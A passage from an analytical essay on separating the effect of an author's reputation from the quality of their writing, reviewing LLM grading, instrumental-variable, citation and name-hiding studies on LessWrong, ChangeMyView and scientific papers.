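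That omission matters less for our purpose because the content effect includes everything in a text that attracts votes, and a false but entertaining essay can attract many. A regression should therefore also adjust for some of the less admirable qualities that Botas had the model score, including how clickable the title is, how controversial the post is, and how likely its ideas are to spread.

The model also scored author fame, based on its prior knowledge of the author and how many posts they had recently written. Fame correlated somewhat more with the epistemic scores than with scores such as clickability. Botas called this "perhaps reassuring" for the community, which it would be if well-known authors reason better. But the same model scored both fame and quality, and it may have given authors higher quality scores because it recognised them. The project reports correlations between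 the scores, not a regression of karma on fame with the quality scores held fixed.

Botas checked the grades by comparing them with karma. With a one-line prompt, the more capable models in the GPT-5 series produced grades that correlated better with karma, and a more careful prompt improved the correlation for the same model. Botas concluded that the grades track real quality to some extent. According to a reply under the post, quality scores correlate more with karma and controversy scores more with the number of comments, so the model isn't just repeating one general impression under several headings.

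Validating a grader by its correlation with karma is circular, because karma already includes the effect of the author's name. Suppose standardised karma depends on quality with a weight of 0.5 and on reputation with a weight of 0.4, and that quality and reputation correlate at 0.5. One grader measures quality with a reliability of 0.5, and its grades correlate with karma at 0.49. A second grader is identical except that it adds half a point for each standard deviation of reputation, and its grades correlate with karma at 0.62. An analyst who chose the grader with the higher correlation would therefore choose the one that favours famous authors.

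Botas acknowledges that a post's text may reveal things about its author that predict karma but don't reflect quality. The correlations were similar for posts written before and after the models' training data ended, which is some evidence that the models had not memorised the scores, but they could still have recognised the authors. One commenter suspected that the grades measured tone or complexity of language, which would also correlate with karma. Another pointed out that a news update with job listings had scored particularly high on epistemic quality.

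### Checking the grades against experts

A better test compares a model's grades with those of people who have studied the text closely. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) did this with 45 papers that experts had reviewed for The Unjournal, which pays for public evaluations of working papers in economics and social science. GPT-5 Pro read each paper and rated it from 0 to 100 on overall quality and six narrower criteria, following the experts' instructions.

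Two experts' ratings of overall quality had a rank correlation of 0.43. GPT-5 Pro's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the average expert rating, or 0.44 after adjusting for an average being less noisy than one person's rating. By this measure, the model agrees with an expert about as well as another expert does. It does worse on ordinary correlation, which was 0.57 between experts and 0.34 between the model and the expert average. The sample is also small, and the 95% interval for the model's rank correlation runs from 0.26 to 0.70.

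So even the experts' ratings are a weak control. Depending on which correlation between experts we take as k, one expert's rating would leave a false coefficient of 0.25 to 0.32 in the example with b = 1 and r = 0.5. Agreement was also much worse on some criteria than on others:

| Criterion | Rank correlation between experts |
|---|---|
| Claims and evidence | 0.40 |
| Methods | 0.36 |
| Logic and communication | 0.23 |
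| Advancing knowledge | 0.18 |
| Relevance to global priorities | 0.13 |
| Open science | −0.03 |

Many alignment essays have no data or formal methods, and readers value them for raising an important consideration. The experts barely agreed on the criteria closest to this, so grades of such essays are probably less reliable than grades of economics papers.

GPT-5 Pro also rated papers about six points higher than the experts did on average, and gave middling ratings to many that the experts considered very good or very bad. Such middling ratings are a problem for studying influential essays. If a model underrates outstanding essays, and those essays tend to come from well-known authors, the quality it missed will appear in the regression as an effect of the authors' names.

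Klotzbücher and colleagues instructed the model to ignore the authors' identities and institutions, which is a weaker control than removing the names. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025) notes that other models have favoured papers attributed to elite institutions. Averaging ten grades per essay would reduce random variation but not any such favouritism. Newer models may grade better than GPT-5 Pro, but an analyst would need blind ratings by people to find out.

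### Representing the text as numbers

In the third kind of control, a program turns each text into a list of numbers and the analyst compares texts with similar numbers, so nobody has to judge quality. Sridhar and Getoor (2019) used this method in *Estimating Causal Effects of Tone in Online Debates* to study how the tone of a reply changes what the other person writes next. Ideology is a confounder there, because two people with opposed ideologies are more likely both to be nasty to each other and to react strongly. Sridhar and Getoor used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to describe each post by its mix of 50 such groups.

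Nobody knows the true effect of tone, so they couldn't check their answer directly. They compared three estimation methods and found that relying on the least stable one would have led them to report effects that the other two did not support. They also compared their representation with a cruder one that recorded only the debate's subject, and concluded that theirs reduced the bias.

This approach is limited for arguments because the topic model used counts of about 400 words per subject. Swapping a premise and a conclusion might make an argument invalid without changing the counts. Modern language models produce much richer representations, but these can capture too much, since an essay's style, examples and links to earlier posts may identify the author. If the text alone is enough to predict who wrote it, adjusting for the representation leaves the analyst with no comparable texts by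 authors of different reputation.

### Reputation on ChangeMyView

The most ambitious study of this kind, *Influence via Ethos* (Manzoor, Chen and colleagues, 2024), controls for the text and uses variation in reputation that is supposed to be unrelated to skill. It examines ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters mark the replies that change their minds, and the forum shows next to each challenger's name how many people they have persuaded, which the study uses as its measure of reputation. The outcome is whether the poster reports a change of mind, which is closer to belief than karma is.

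Manzoor (2020) describes the method in slides for a talk, *Equitable Persuasion in Incentivized Deliberation*. The data cover 1,026,201 debates between March 2013 and October 2019. A debate is one challenger's exchange with one poster, and challengers succeeded in 3.5% of them. Challengers' average reputation was 15.9 but the median was 1, so in many debates the challenger had persuaded hardly anyone before.

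The analysis first adjusts for skill, defined as the share of past debates that the challenger won. A challenger who has won 10 of 200 debates has the same measured skill as one who has won 1 of 20, but ten times the reputation. The analysis also includes a constant for each opinion, so that it compares only challengers who replied to the same post, because some people are easier to persuade and experienced challengers may know how to find them.

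These steps don't deal with skill that changes over time, so Manzoor and colleagues looked for an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only through reputation. They chose the average position of the challenger's past replies in the queue of responses to a post. Later replies get less of the poster's attention, and people have probably already made the best points. Challengers who have often replied late should therefore have persuaded fewer people for reasons unrelated to how well they argue. If they are also less persuasive today, by this reasoning, the cause must be their lower reputation. To estimate the effect of reputation, the analysis divides the difference in persuasion per place of average past position by the difference in reputation per place. It also adjusts for the position of the current reply, because people who usually reply late may have done so again.

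The last part is the text control. Manzoor and colleagues used double machine learning, which works as follows:

1. On one part of the data, train neural networks to predict five things from the opinion and the words of the reply: whether it persuaded, and the challenger's reputation, skill, current position and average past position.
2. On the rest of the data, subtract each prediction from the actual value, which leaves the part that the words and the opinion don't explain.
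3. Use what is left of past position as an instrument to estimate the effect of what is left of reputation on what is left of persuasion.

The method is "double" because it removes the influence of the text from both the outcome and the other variables. A small error in one prediction then does little harm unless another prediction has a matching error. Splitting the data prevents the networks from memorising the debates they are meant to adjust.

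Ten more points of reputation increased the chance of persuasion by 31%, from 3.5% to about 4.6%. (Manzoor's slides give 26%.) Reputation's share of the combined effect of reputation and skill was slightly larger for long replies than for short ones (89% against 82%). It was smaller when the poster had written a long opinion (83% against 90%). Manzoor's interpretation is that people rely more on reputation when a reply takes effort to read, and less when they are invested in the issue. Alignment essays are long, but their readers are often invested, so it's unclear whether those readers would rely on reputation more or less.

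### How far to trust the 31%

The text control seems to have done little. Its input was a list of 4,926 numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary. According to the slides, the network that predicted average past position had a typical error of 13.2 places, while the standard deviation of past position was 13.0. For skill, both figures were 3.7 percentage points, so the networks predicted these two variables no better than guessing the average every time. A reply's words may be unrelated to the challenger's past position, which would support the instrument's validity, or the networks may have missed a relationship that exists. In either case, the study's result depends mainly on the instrument and the skill measure, and tells us little about whether one can adjust for the quality of an argument.

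The instrument is statistically strong, with an F-statistic of 3,339 against a common rule-of-thumb minimum of 10. But the F-statistic measures only how well past position predicts reputation. The instrument must also satisfy the exclusion restriction, which means that past position affects persuasion only through reputation, and nobody can test this directly.

Even a small violation of this assumption could account for the whole estimate. A difference of one place in average past position goes with a difference of about 0.18 points of reputation, and the published estimate is 0.11 percentage points of persuasion per point of reputation. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02 percentage points per place, or two successes in 10,000 debates. If people whose past replies came one place later are less persuasive by that much for any other reason, the estimate could arise even if reputation had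 no effect.

People who reply early may, for example, be online more and answer follow-up questions faster, which helps to persuade a poster but doesn't show up in the wording of the first reply. They may also have had longer exchanges with posters and learned more from them. But Manzoor tested whether the same challengers did better as they took part in more debates, and found no detectable improvement.

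Measuring skill by success rate creates another difficulty. Reputation is the number of past successes, which equals the success rate times the number of past debates, so among challengers with the same success rate, those with more reputation have debated more. With skill held fixed, the instrument must therefore work largely through how often people choose to debate, rather than through the bad luck of arriving late. Challengers who usually arrive late also face stiffer competition, so they may be better debaters than others with the same success rate, which would make the estimate too low.

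The 31% figure depends on this instrument, but the finding that reputation persuades on ChangeMyView has other support. *Status Biases in Deliberation Online*, a randomised experiment by Manzoor, Jo and Montgomery, also found an effect of status there.

### An instrument for an alignment forum

Most events that raise an author's reputation in alignment would fail the exclusion restriction. A job at a leading AI company makes a researcher better known, but it also provides access to unreleased models and to colleagues who improve drafts. Curation also makes an author better known, but moderators choose posts they consider good.

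On LessWrong, the closest equivalent to past position is past crowding. A post that appears on the same day as several very popular ones will rank below them and probably get fewer readers. By chance, this has happened to some authors more than others, and some published when Inkhaven was producing many posts. An analyst could average the crowding around each author's earlier posts and use it as an instrument for their current reputation, while adjusting for the crowding around the current post. Authors have less control over this instrument than ChangeMyView challengers have over their position, because challengers know more about how many replies are already there than authors know about what others are about to publish.

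Crowding could still affect later posts in other ways. A post that few people see gets few comments, so its author learns less from it and may write worse posts later, which would make reputation look more important than it is. Authors whose first posts got little attention may also give up, and those who continue may be unusually determined, which would make reputation look less important than it is.

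Sample size may be the bigger obstacle. The F-statistic grows roughly in proportion to the amount of data, so an instrument as strong as the one on ChangeMyView would have an F-statistic of about 16 with 5,000 posts and about 3 with 1,000. A weak instrument biases the estimate towards that of an ordinary regression, which is biased by skill. Crowding would also be weakest as an instrument for the authors people most want to know about, because their good and bad luck average out over a hundred posts.

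A forum could create a better instrument by choosing some new authors at random and showing their first posts a little higher on the front page for a day. Months later, it could compare the karma of their next posts with that of other newcomers' next posts. The random choice would remove differences in initial skill, though not the extra practice and feedback that come with more readers. Blind raters could check for those effects by grading both groups' later posts. Noisy grades would do much less harm here than in a regression, because random errors would average out over each group.

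## What do citations show, and what happens to old texts when an author's standing changes?

Karma mostly reflects what readers thought of a post in its first days. Citations show whether other authors used it, sometimes years later, which is closer to what people mean when they call an essay influential. Citations also continue after the author's reputation has changed, so an analyst can observe how that change affects how often an existing text is cited.

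### How citations differ from votes

Citations come more slowly than votes and from fewer people, because anyone with an account can vote on a post within minutes, but only someone who writes a paper can cite one. Petersen, Fortunato and colleagues (2013) found in *Reputation and Impact in Academic Careers* that a paper's yearly citations typically peak a few years after it appears.

A citation often requires no closer reading than a vote. *Status drives how we cite* reports a survey in which 9,380 authors of papers from 2015 rated how much 17,154 of their references had influenced their research choices. They rated the influence "minor" or "very minor" in 54% of cases, where "very minor" meant that the paper would have been much the same without the reference. Authors also knew less about the contents of references they had found late in a project, after they had made most of their research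 choices.

References to famous papers more often reflected real influence. Comparing references chosen by the same author, the researchers estimated a 6% chance of major influence for a cited paper with one citation, 16% for one with 1,000 and 21% for one with 10,000. Authors also tended to discover highly cited papers earlier in a project, and more often through colleagues or talks. Citation counts may therefore understate how much more influential a famous paper is than an obscure one. These comparisons don't show that fame is the cause, because colleagues would also recommend better papers more often.

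### Counting links between posts

Scholarly indexes cover alignment writing badly. They are built around papers and their reference lists, so a post that a hundred other posts link to may have no citations. Studies of the field can also leave out most of this writing. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and excluded arXiv preprints, partly because they lack peer review. That suits a study of co-authorship, but an analyst who used the same collection to study influential essays would miss nearly all of them.

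Ideas in alignment also tend to appear in posts before papers. In 2018, members of the Alignment Forum were discussing "daemons", unintended optimising processes that might arise inside a trained AI system. Evan Hubinger and colleagues called them "mesa-optimisers" in a 2019 paper, which researchers now usually cite for the idea. A citation regression would attribute all of this uptake to the paper's authors. People may cite the paper because it explains the idea better than the earlier posts or because its authors are better known, and the citation count doesn't show which.

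LessWrong has its own equivalent of citations, because it records which posts link to which others and calls these links pingbacks. One tally of posts from 2022 has these six at the top:

| Post | Author | Karma | Links | Links from other authors | Average karma of linking posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Ruin | Eliezer Yudkowsky | 870 | 159 | 157 | 79 |
| Simulators | janus | 612 | 128 | 123 | 60 |
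| A central AI alignment problem | Nate Soares | 273 | 97 | 90 | 80 |
| Without specific countermeasures | Ajeya Cotra | 367 | 84 | 84 | 61 |
| Death With Dignity | Eliezer Yudkowsky | 334 | 74 | 73 | 110 |
| Reward is not the optimization target | TurnTrout | 341 | 63 | 46 | 72 |

Soares's post has the least karma of the six but the third most links, so links and karma measure different things. An analyst should exclude authors' links to their own posts, which make up 17 of the 63 links to TurnTrout's post but only 2 of the 159 to "AGI Ruin".

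The tally also adds the karma of the linking posts, so links from popular posts count for more. By that measure "Death With Dignity" ranks above "Simulators", despite having 54 fewer links. But the karma of the linking posts depends partly on who wrote them, so this weighting brings back the influence of authors' names, which counting links was supposed to avoid.

People also link to texts they disagree with. Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* responds to "AGI Ruin" and disputes much of it. People may be more willing to write a long rebuttal to a famous author, in which case the author's name increases the number of links without making anyone more likely to believe the argument.

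### A model of citations with an author term

Nobody seems to have run a regression of these links on authors' reputations, but Petersen and colleagues did something similar for scientific papers. They followed 83,693 papers by 450 physicists, cell biologists and mathematicians, most of them highly cited. Their model treats the number of citations a paper gets next year as a product:

new citations = (citations so far)^π × e^(−age/τ) × (author's total citations)^ρ × luck

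The first term lets papers with many citations attract more. The second makes the rate fall as the paper ages, more slowly when τ is larger. The third is the author term. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so ρ plays the same role as b in the karma regression.

Petersen and colleagues noticed that papers gain citations differently once they have a certain number, so they estimated the exponents separately below and above a threshold for each field.

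| Scientists | Threshold | ρ below | ρ above | π below | π above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-cited physicists | 40 | 0.22 | −0.07 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| Top-cited cell biologists | 100 | 0.26 | −0.06 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Top-cited mathematicians | 20 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

A physics paper with fewer than 40 citations tends to gain 66% more citations a year when its author has ten times as many total citations (10^0.22 is about 1.66). For mathematicians the figure is 38%. Petersen and colleagues suggest that prestige may matter less in mathematics because teams are small and results follow from axioms. If that is right, alignment essays may be closer to the other two fields, since few such essays contain anything as easy to check as a proof.

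The advantage would compound, because citations attract more citations. Suppose two physics papers start with almost no citations and, at any given citation count, one gains citations 66% faster than the other. With π = 0.43, the faster one will have about 2.4 times as many citations as the other at the same age (1.66 to the power 1/0.57), until it reaches the threshold.

Above the threshold of 40 citations, the author term is close to zero, and a physics paper gains new citations almost in proportion to those it already has, whoever wrote it. But the author's name may still have an effect. If it helped the paper reach 40 citations two years early, all the later growth starts from that lead, and the model attributes this growth to the paper.

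### Why the author term may be skill

Petersen and colleagues acknowledge that an author's total citations don't measure the quality of the research. Skill is therefore a confounder when they pool all the scientists in a field, as it is in a karma regression without author constants. Their model can adjust for the quality of an author's next paper only through the citations that paper already has, and three citations are weak evidence of quality.

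The same problem could explain why the author term fades. A paper's citation count is like a grade that becomes more reliable as citations accumulate. In the earlier example of a noisy grade, where reputation has no effect, a grade with a reliability of 0.2 leaves a false coefficient of 0.42 on reputation, while a grade with a reliability of 0.95 leaves one of 0.03. So even if nobody in a field looked at names, an analyst could find a large author term for new papers and almost none for well-cited ones.

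Petersen and colleagues also fitted the model to each scientist's papers separately, and the exponents in the table are averages of those results. Like an author fixed effect, this controls for stable skill but not for things that grow along with total citations, such as experience, laboratory size and number of collaborators. Scientific output also grew by about 5% a year, which gives every paper more chances to be cited. They found the same pattern after adding terms for each year, which control for this growth in output but not for the other factors.

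The 66% is also a comparison between two different scientists, but the exponent behind it comes from changes within a scientist's career. Becoming ten times as well cited over thirty years may not have the same effect as being ten times as well cited as a colleague.

### Showing some authors the citation count

The survey for *Status drives how we cite* included an experiment that avoids most of these problems. A randomly chosen 15% of respondents saw each reference's citation count and its rank among papers in the same field and year, while the rest saw the reference without this information. Everyone then rated the reference against others in its field on a percentile scale, where 50 meant a typical paper.

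For references in the less cited half, seeing the count lowered the ratings:

| Rating | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Overall quality | −2.9 |
| Significance | −3.6 |
| Novelty | −3.7 |
| Generalisability | −4.9 |
| Validity | −2.1 (not significant) |

For the more cited half, the count made almost no difference. Without it, respondents rated the overall quality of the more cited papers 4.7 points higher than that of the less cited ones, and with it the gap was 7.1 points. These are modest effects, since the ratings have a standard deviation of about 17 points. But they fall on most papers. When the researchers fitted straight lines to the ratings, they concluded that showing the count hurts all but roughly the top 10% of papers. (The coefficients in their table imply the top 15%.)

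This effect is on judgement alone, because all the respondents had already found and cited the paper. Many may have known roughly how famous it was, and the researchers suspect that the effect would be larger on people seeing a paper for the first time. The effect also comes from the paper's status, not the author's, since both groups saw the same reference with the same names.

If readers treat karma as these respondents treated citation counts, the effect of an author's name could last longer than the attention it first brings. This would mainly disadvantage posts that received little karma early on, including good ones by unknown authors.

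### Papers from before a prize

Researchers can use a status shock, such as a prize, to study the effect of an author's standing while the text stays the same. The simplest method is to compare the number of links to an essay before and after its author wins. But essays also gain or lose links for other reasons, such as age or renewed interest in the topic, so the analyst needs a similar essay by someone who did not win. Suppose the winner's essay got 10 links in the year before the prize and 14 in the year after, while the similar essay went from 10 to 12. The estimated effect of the prize is 2 links, because the winner's essay would probably have gained the other 2 anyway. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design.

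*Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2012) used this design to study appointments by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American foundation that gives leading biomedical researchers a prestigious title and a large budget. The paper's title refers to the "Matthew effect", the sociologist Robert Merton's name for the tendency of eminent scientists to get more credit than others for similar work.

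They began with the conventional approach, comparing papers that HHMI scientists published after their appointment with papers by similar scientists who had won early-career prizes. The HHMI papers received about 10 more citations each, or 12% more. When they also required both papers in a pair to come from the same journal, the advantage shrank by more than a third. The rest could reflect better work, since the appointment pays for equipment and staff.

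For the main test, they used only papers from before the appointment, because the appointment could not have changed their quality. They tried to match each one with a paper by one of the early-career prize winners. The two papers had to come from the same journal and year, have a similar number of authors, and list the scientist in the same position. They also had to have gained citations at nearly the same rate up to the year before the appointment. This produced matches for 3,636 of 7,469 papers. Citations by the papers' own authors were not counted.

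On average, the appointment made little difference to these papers. Citations rose slightly in the first year, and then the advantage shrank. Papers that were already two or more years old showed no visible gain in the graphs, although a regression found some effect on older papers, especially those from five years before the appointment. Papers published the year before the appointment gained much more, with about three extra citations in the first year and 24 over ten years, or about 35% more than the matched papers' ten-year average of 68.

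A regression on the 549 pairs from that last year gives an average gain of 1.9 citations a year, with a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 3.5. The gain also varied a lot between papers and authors:

| Characteristic | Extra citations a year if true | If false |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact journal | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Novel topic | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Draws on distant fields | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| Author already well cited | 0.3 | 2.9 |
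| Author relatively young | 5.2 | 1.6 |

Azoulay and colleagues conclude that readers rely on status mainly when they are unsure how good a paper is. Readers have little other evidence about a new paper on an unfamiliar topic, while an older paper has its own record. This matches the argument that reputation should count for more when a claim is hard to check. It also suggests that status would have larger effects for alignment essays than for most biomedical papers.

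### What else could explain the 24 citations

The effect is largest for papers published in the year before the appointment, but the matching is also weakest there. Those papers had at most about a year of citations, so two with equal counts could differ considerably in quality. HHMI's selection committee consisted almost entirely of members of the National Academy of Sciences, who could probably recognise an excellent new paper before its citations showed it. If they appointed its author partly for that reason, the paper would have gained more citations than its match even if the appointment itself had no effect. Committees would also have the most information beyond citations when a paper is novel or an author is young, so this explanation predicts much the same pattern as reliance on status.

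Azoulay and colleagues also checked whether the extra citations came from committee members who had read the papers during the selection. Nearly all of those citations came from outside the scientific elite, which makes this explanation unlikely. But the finding doesn't show that the two papers in each pair were equally good.

The authors were less well matched than the papers. The HHMI scientists had finished their degrees about six years later, on average, than the comparison scientists, so more of them may have been rising in their fields. The appointment also came with money, which may have helped their laboratories publish more follow-up work. That work could lead other researchers to the earlier papers even if nobody cared about the HHMI title.

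The estimate would cover only part of the author effect even without these problems. It measures the effect of a prominent scientist becoming more prominent, which is probably smaller than the effect of having a known name rather than an unknown one. It also leaves out the benefit to later work, as Azoulay and colleagues point out.

An analyst could apply the same design to LessWrong, using prizes, prominent jobs or public controversies as the shocks and links from other authors as the outcome. The main difficulty is that old posts get few links. Suppose a prize-winner has 30 older posts that each get one new link a year, and the prize raises this by 35%. Their yearly total rises from 30 links to about 40, while the total for 30 matched posts stays at 30. If links arrive independently, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 11 links, slightly more than the effect. The analyst would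 need about nine such events to have a good chance of detecting the effect, and more if links come in bursts, as they usually do.

### An old post in LessWrong's yearly review

Prizes only raise an author's standing. The best-known example on LessWrong of a name apparently counting against an old text comes from the site's yearly review, in which members vote on posts that are roughly one to two years old. In the first review, 59 members voted on 75 nominated posts from 2018, and the results would help the site's team choose posts for a book. The team left authors' names off the voting page, but voters saw the name as soon as they opened a post, and regular readers would have remembered who wrote many of the posts anyway.

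One nominated post ended with a score of about −140. Each voter had 500 points, and a vote of strength n used n(n + 1)/2 of them, so one person could lower a post's score by at most 31. At least five people must therefore have voted against it. An organiser of the review thought that the post's main idea was basically true, but that the post was not among the best 35 of the year. The organiser thought it might have scored below zero on its merits, but that an author-blind vote would probably not have produced −140, and attributed the score to voters who didn't want the author represented in a book of the site's best writing.

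This is strong evidence that names influenced at least one result, but we can't estimate by how much without knowing how the post would have scored in a blind vote. There was also no matched post by another author for comparison. Because the vote affected what went into a book, members could vote against the post without thinking any less of its argument. For this reason, the organiser wanted future reviews to ask about truth and usefulness separately from reputation.

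The review also provides a check on karma. Across the nominated posts, one reader found a correlation of 0.355 between karma and review votes, or 0.425 without the post at −140. Karma therefore accounts for about 13% of the variance in review votes, or 18% without that post. With only 75 posts, the 95% interval around 0.355 runs from about 0.14 to 0.54.

The rest of the variance has several possible sources, so it can't all be treated as hype or prestige that had worn off. Members rarely nominate posts with little karma, and leaving those out tends to lower the correlation. The review votes are also noisy. The median post had 17 voters, and moderate votes from two or three people could move it about ten places. Names could raise the correlation if voters favoured the same authors on both occasions, or lower it if an author's standing changed in between.

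One reader noticed that the relationship seemed to disappear above about 150 karma, and took this as weak evidence that popular posts attract votes because they are already popular. Someone else pointed out that LessWrong introduced separate weak and strong votes in June 2018, so karma from the two halves of that year isn't quite comparable.

The result also depended on whose votes were counted. When the team counted only the votes of Alignment Forum members, a technical post about the "daemons" mentioned above rose into the top ten overall, though its text and author were the same in both counts.

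Nobody seems to have published a comparable coefficient for later reviews. *2019 Review* reports the votes of 88 members on 116 posts. In it, habryka of the LessWrong team describes "little correlation" between votes and karma in both years, without giving a number. Habryka sees this as a sign that the review adds information, although 0.355 is modest rather than negligible. On the EA Forum, a member compared karma rankings with a review of the movement's first decade and found a correlation of 0.47. But the member gave every post outside the top 371 by karma the same arbitrary rank, so that figure isn't comparable either.

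Later reviews would allow a better estimate, since the number of voters had grown to 333 by the review of 2022 posts (*Voting Results for the 2022 Review*). But the overall results alone can't separate the effect of a name from the effect of an argument. In *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, Joe Carlsmith has the winning post and six of the top 50, which could happen if voters favoured his name or if he wrote several of the year's best posts.

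LessWrong's team could compare these votes with each post's karma a month after publication. Among posts with similar early karma, the team could check whether those whose authors had since become better known did better in the review. It would have to allow for later work that makes an earlier post more valuable. If an author's next three posts build on an idea and show that it is useful, readers have good reason to rate the original more highly, even if they have forgotten who wrote it.

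## What happens when a forum hides names or status from its readers?

A forum can study the effect of names without waiting for a prize or a scandal to change an author's reputation. Each time someone loads a comment, the forum's software can randomly show or hide the author's name, with equal probability. Suppose 80 of 1,000 readers upvote a comment when they see the name, and 60 of another 1,000 upvote it when they don't. Both groups read the same words by the same person, so the author's skill can't explain the gap. Random assignment also makes the two groups of readers alike, apart from chance. The best estimate is that the name raised the chance of an upvote by 2 percentage points. This method doesn't require the analyst to grade the comment's quality or find an instrumental variable.

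These people are already reading the page, so this mostly measures the name's effect on their judgement, not on reach, although a familiar name may also make someone scrolling through a thread stop and read. It also doesn't show what the comment would score on a site without names, because other people have already voted after seeing the name, and their votes may have moved the comment up the page for everyone.

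### 350,000 comments on a news site

For *Identity effects in social media*, Taylor, Muchnik and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment on a website similar to Reddit. For each viewer, the site randomly chose which comments to show with a username and which without. According to a statement by the MIT Sloan School of Management (2022), the experiment lasted 89 weeks and covered nearly 350,000 comments that 3,725 people wrote and more than 6,400 people viewed.

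Most viewings included the name. In an early version of the study, according to Taylor's *New Working Paper*, 5% of viewers could not see who had written a given comment. The published analysis uses about 12.6 million viewings, or 36 per comment. If the 5% still applied, a typical comment had fewer than two viewings without a name. The researchers therefore couldn't measure the effect of the name on any single comment and had to combine many comments.

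The commenters wrote 94 comments each on average, so regular viewers probably recognised many of the names. In this respect the site is more like LessWrong than a large subreddit. But an alignment essay takes much longer to read and check than a comment, so the author's name may matter more for an essay.

Showing names raised upvotes slightly on average. People with good reputations got more upvotes and replies when their names were visible, but people with poor reputations got fewer of both and more downvotes. Viewers also voted faster when they could see a name, which Taylor and colleagues take as a sign that they were using mental shortcuts. That seems right, but the shortcuts weren't necessarily mistaken, because someone who sensibly treats a good track record as evidence would also vote faster.

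A name can change a comment's score in two ways. It may prompt admirers and critics to vote when they otherwise wouldn't, or it may change what someone thinks of the comment. Taylor reports that both happened. The second is closer to what people mean when they suspect that a famous author's argument gets too much credit, but an analyst who has only a post's total karma can't tell the two apart.

### What the 28% to 61% is a share of

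The study's best-known result is that names account for 28% to 61% of the variation in voting associated with three characteristics of the commenter. These are production (how much the person had posted), reputation (how others had voted on their earlier comments) and reciprocity (how the commenter and the viewer had voted on each other's content). For reputation, the model is roughly:

upvote = β × reputation + δ × name shown + γ × reputation × name shown + viewer constant + commenter constant + error

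The outcome is 1 if the viewer upvoted the comment and 0 if not. β is the relationship between reputation and upvotes when viewers can't see the name, and γ is how much steeper that relationship becomes when they can. The percentage is |γ| / (|β| + |γ|).

| Characteristic | Vote | β (no name) | γ (added by the name) | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Up | 0.424 | 0.163 | 28% |
| Reputation | Down | −0.129 | −0.199 | 61% |
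| Production | Up | −0.207 | 0.127 | 38% |
| Production | Down | 0.060 | 0.064 | 52% |
| Reciprocity | Up | 3.055 | 2.495 | 45% |
| Reciprocity | Down | −0.934 | −1.183 | 56% |

The 28% is a share of the link between reputation and upvotes, not of the upvotes themselves. The coefficient on reputation is 0.587 when the site shows names and 0.424 when it hides them, a drop of 0.163, or 28%.

Names account for most of the link between reputation and downvotes, but that link is a small part of why people downvote. MIT Sloan interpreted the 61% as meaning that names explained over half of the variance in whether people voted up or down. This can't be right, because the whole model for downvotes explains only about 4% of the variance, even with a constant for every viewer and every commenter.

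People who had posted more got fewer upvotes when their names were hidden (−0.207). Showing their names reduced this disadvantage by 61%, to −0.080. The formula's figure of 38% isn't a share of anything, because the formula ignores the signs and adds together two effects that work in opposite directions.

The other 72% of the link between reputation and upvotes probably leaves out a large part of the content effect, which is stable differences in skill between commenters. The model has a constant for each commenter, so β comes from comparing the same person's comments at times of higher and lower reputation. β may also include some of the name's effect. If the site listed popular comments first, as Reddit does, then viewers who couldn't see the names still saw comments in an order that names had influenced.

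The coin toss shows that revealing the name helps people with high reputations more than people with low ones. It doesn't show that reputation causes this difference, γ, because people with high reputations may also have more friends on the site or more recognisable usernames.

### Rerunning the analysis

Chand, Weiß and Gutzeit (2024), in *A Comment on Identity Effects in Social Media*, ran the original code on the original data and reported a range of 15% to 60%. The lower end is below the original 28% because it is the figure for replies, which the original range left out. The original figure for replies and reputation was 25%, and in both analyses the underlying γ was too small to distinguish from zero. For votes alone, the rerun gives 26% to 60%, almost the same as the original range. Chand and colleagues attribute the remaining differences mainly to how the software handled missing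 values, which added about 1,400 observations to the model.

Chand and colleagues also tried a mixed-effects model, which treats the viewer and commenter constants as random draws from a distribution. The percentages for votes hardly changed, but the intervals became much narrower. For the average effect of a name on upvotes, the interval went from 0.02–0.38 to 0.15–0.25. They see this as stronger evidence for the original claims. But their model lets commenters differ in how many votes they usually get, while the effect of showing their name can vary only with production and reputation. If that effect also varies for other reasons, as it probably does, the new intervals are too narrow.

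So the calculation is sound, but it is still one experiment on one site. Another experiment, on ChangeMyView, measured persuasion instead of votes.

### Hiding status on ChangeMyView

Emaad Manzoor, who used past reply position as an instrument for reputation on ChangeMyView, also ran an experiment there with Yohan Jo and Alan Montgomery. Challengers on the forum earn a point, called a delta, for each poster they persuade. From 27 December 2020 to 5 March 2021, the researchers hid the delta totals shown beside the usernames of 9,981 of the 19,965 challengers who had at least one delta. They divided the challengers into seven bands by number of deltas and randomly chose half of each band. The forum's software restored a challenger's total whenever they won a new delta, so the researchers ran a script every minute to remove it again.

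The outcome was each challenger's persuasion rate, the share of the posts they challenged whose authors changed their minds.

| Deltas before the experiment | Challengers | Effect of hiding the total (percentage points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 18,892 | −0.1 | 0.56 |
| 10–39 | 844 | +1.2 | 0.010 |
| 40 or more | 229 | −2.3 | 0.043 |
| All | 19,965 | −0.1 | 0.68 |

Hiding the total raised the middle group's persuasion rate from about 1.4% to 2.6% and lowered the top group's from about 5.7% to 3.3%. These two groups make up only 5% of the challengers. The average effect is close to zero mainly because hiding the total made almost no difference to the other 95%. Manzoor and colleagues instead attribute it to the two groups' results cancelling out.

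Usernames stayed visible, and a challenger with no total shown looked exactly like someone who had never persuaded anyone. For the middle group, the experiment therefore compared a visible record of, say, 15 deltas with an apparent record of none, and the apparent beginner did better. Manzoor and colleagues suggest that posters notice a moderate total but think poorly of it. This is hard to reconcile with the instrument study's estimate that more reputation makes a challenger more persuasive.

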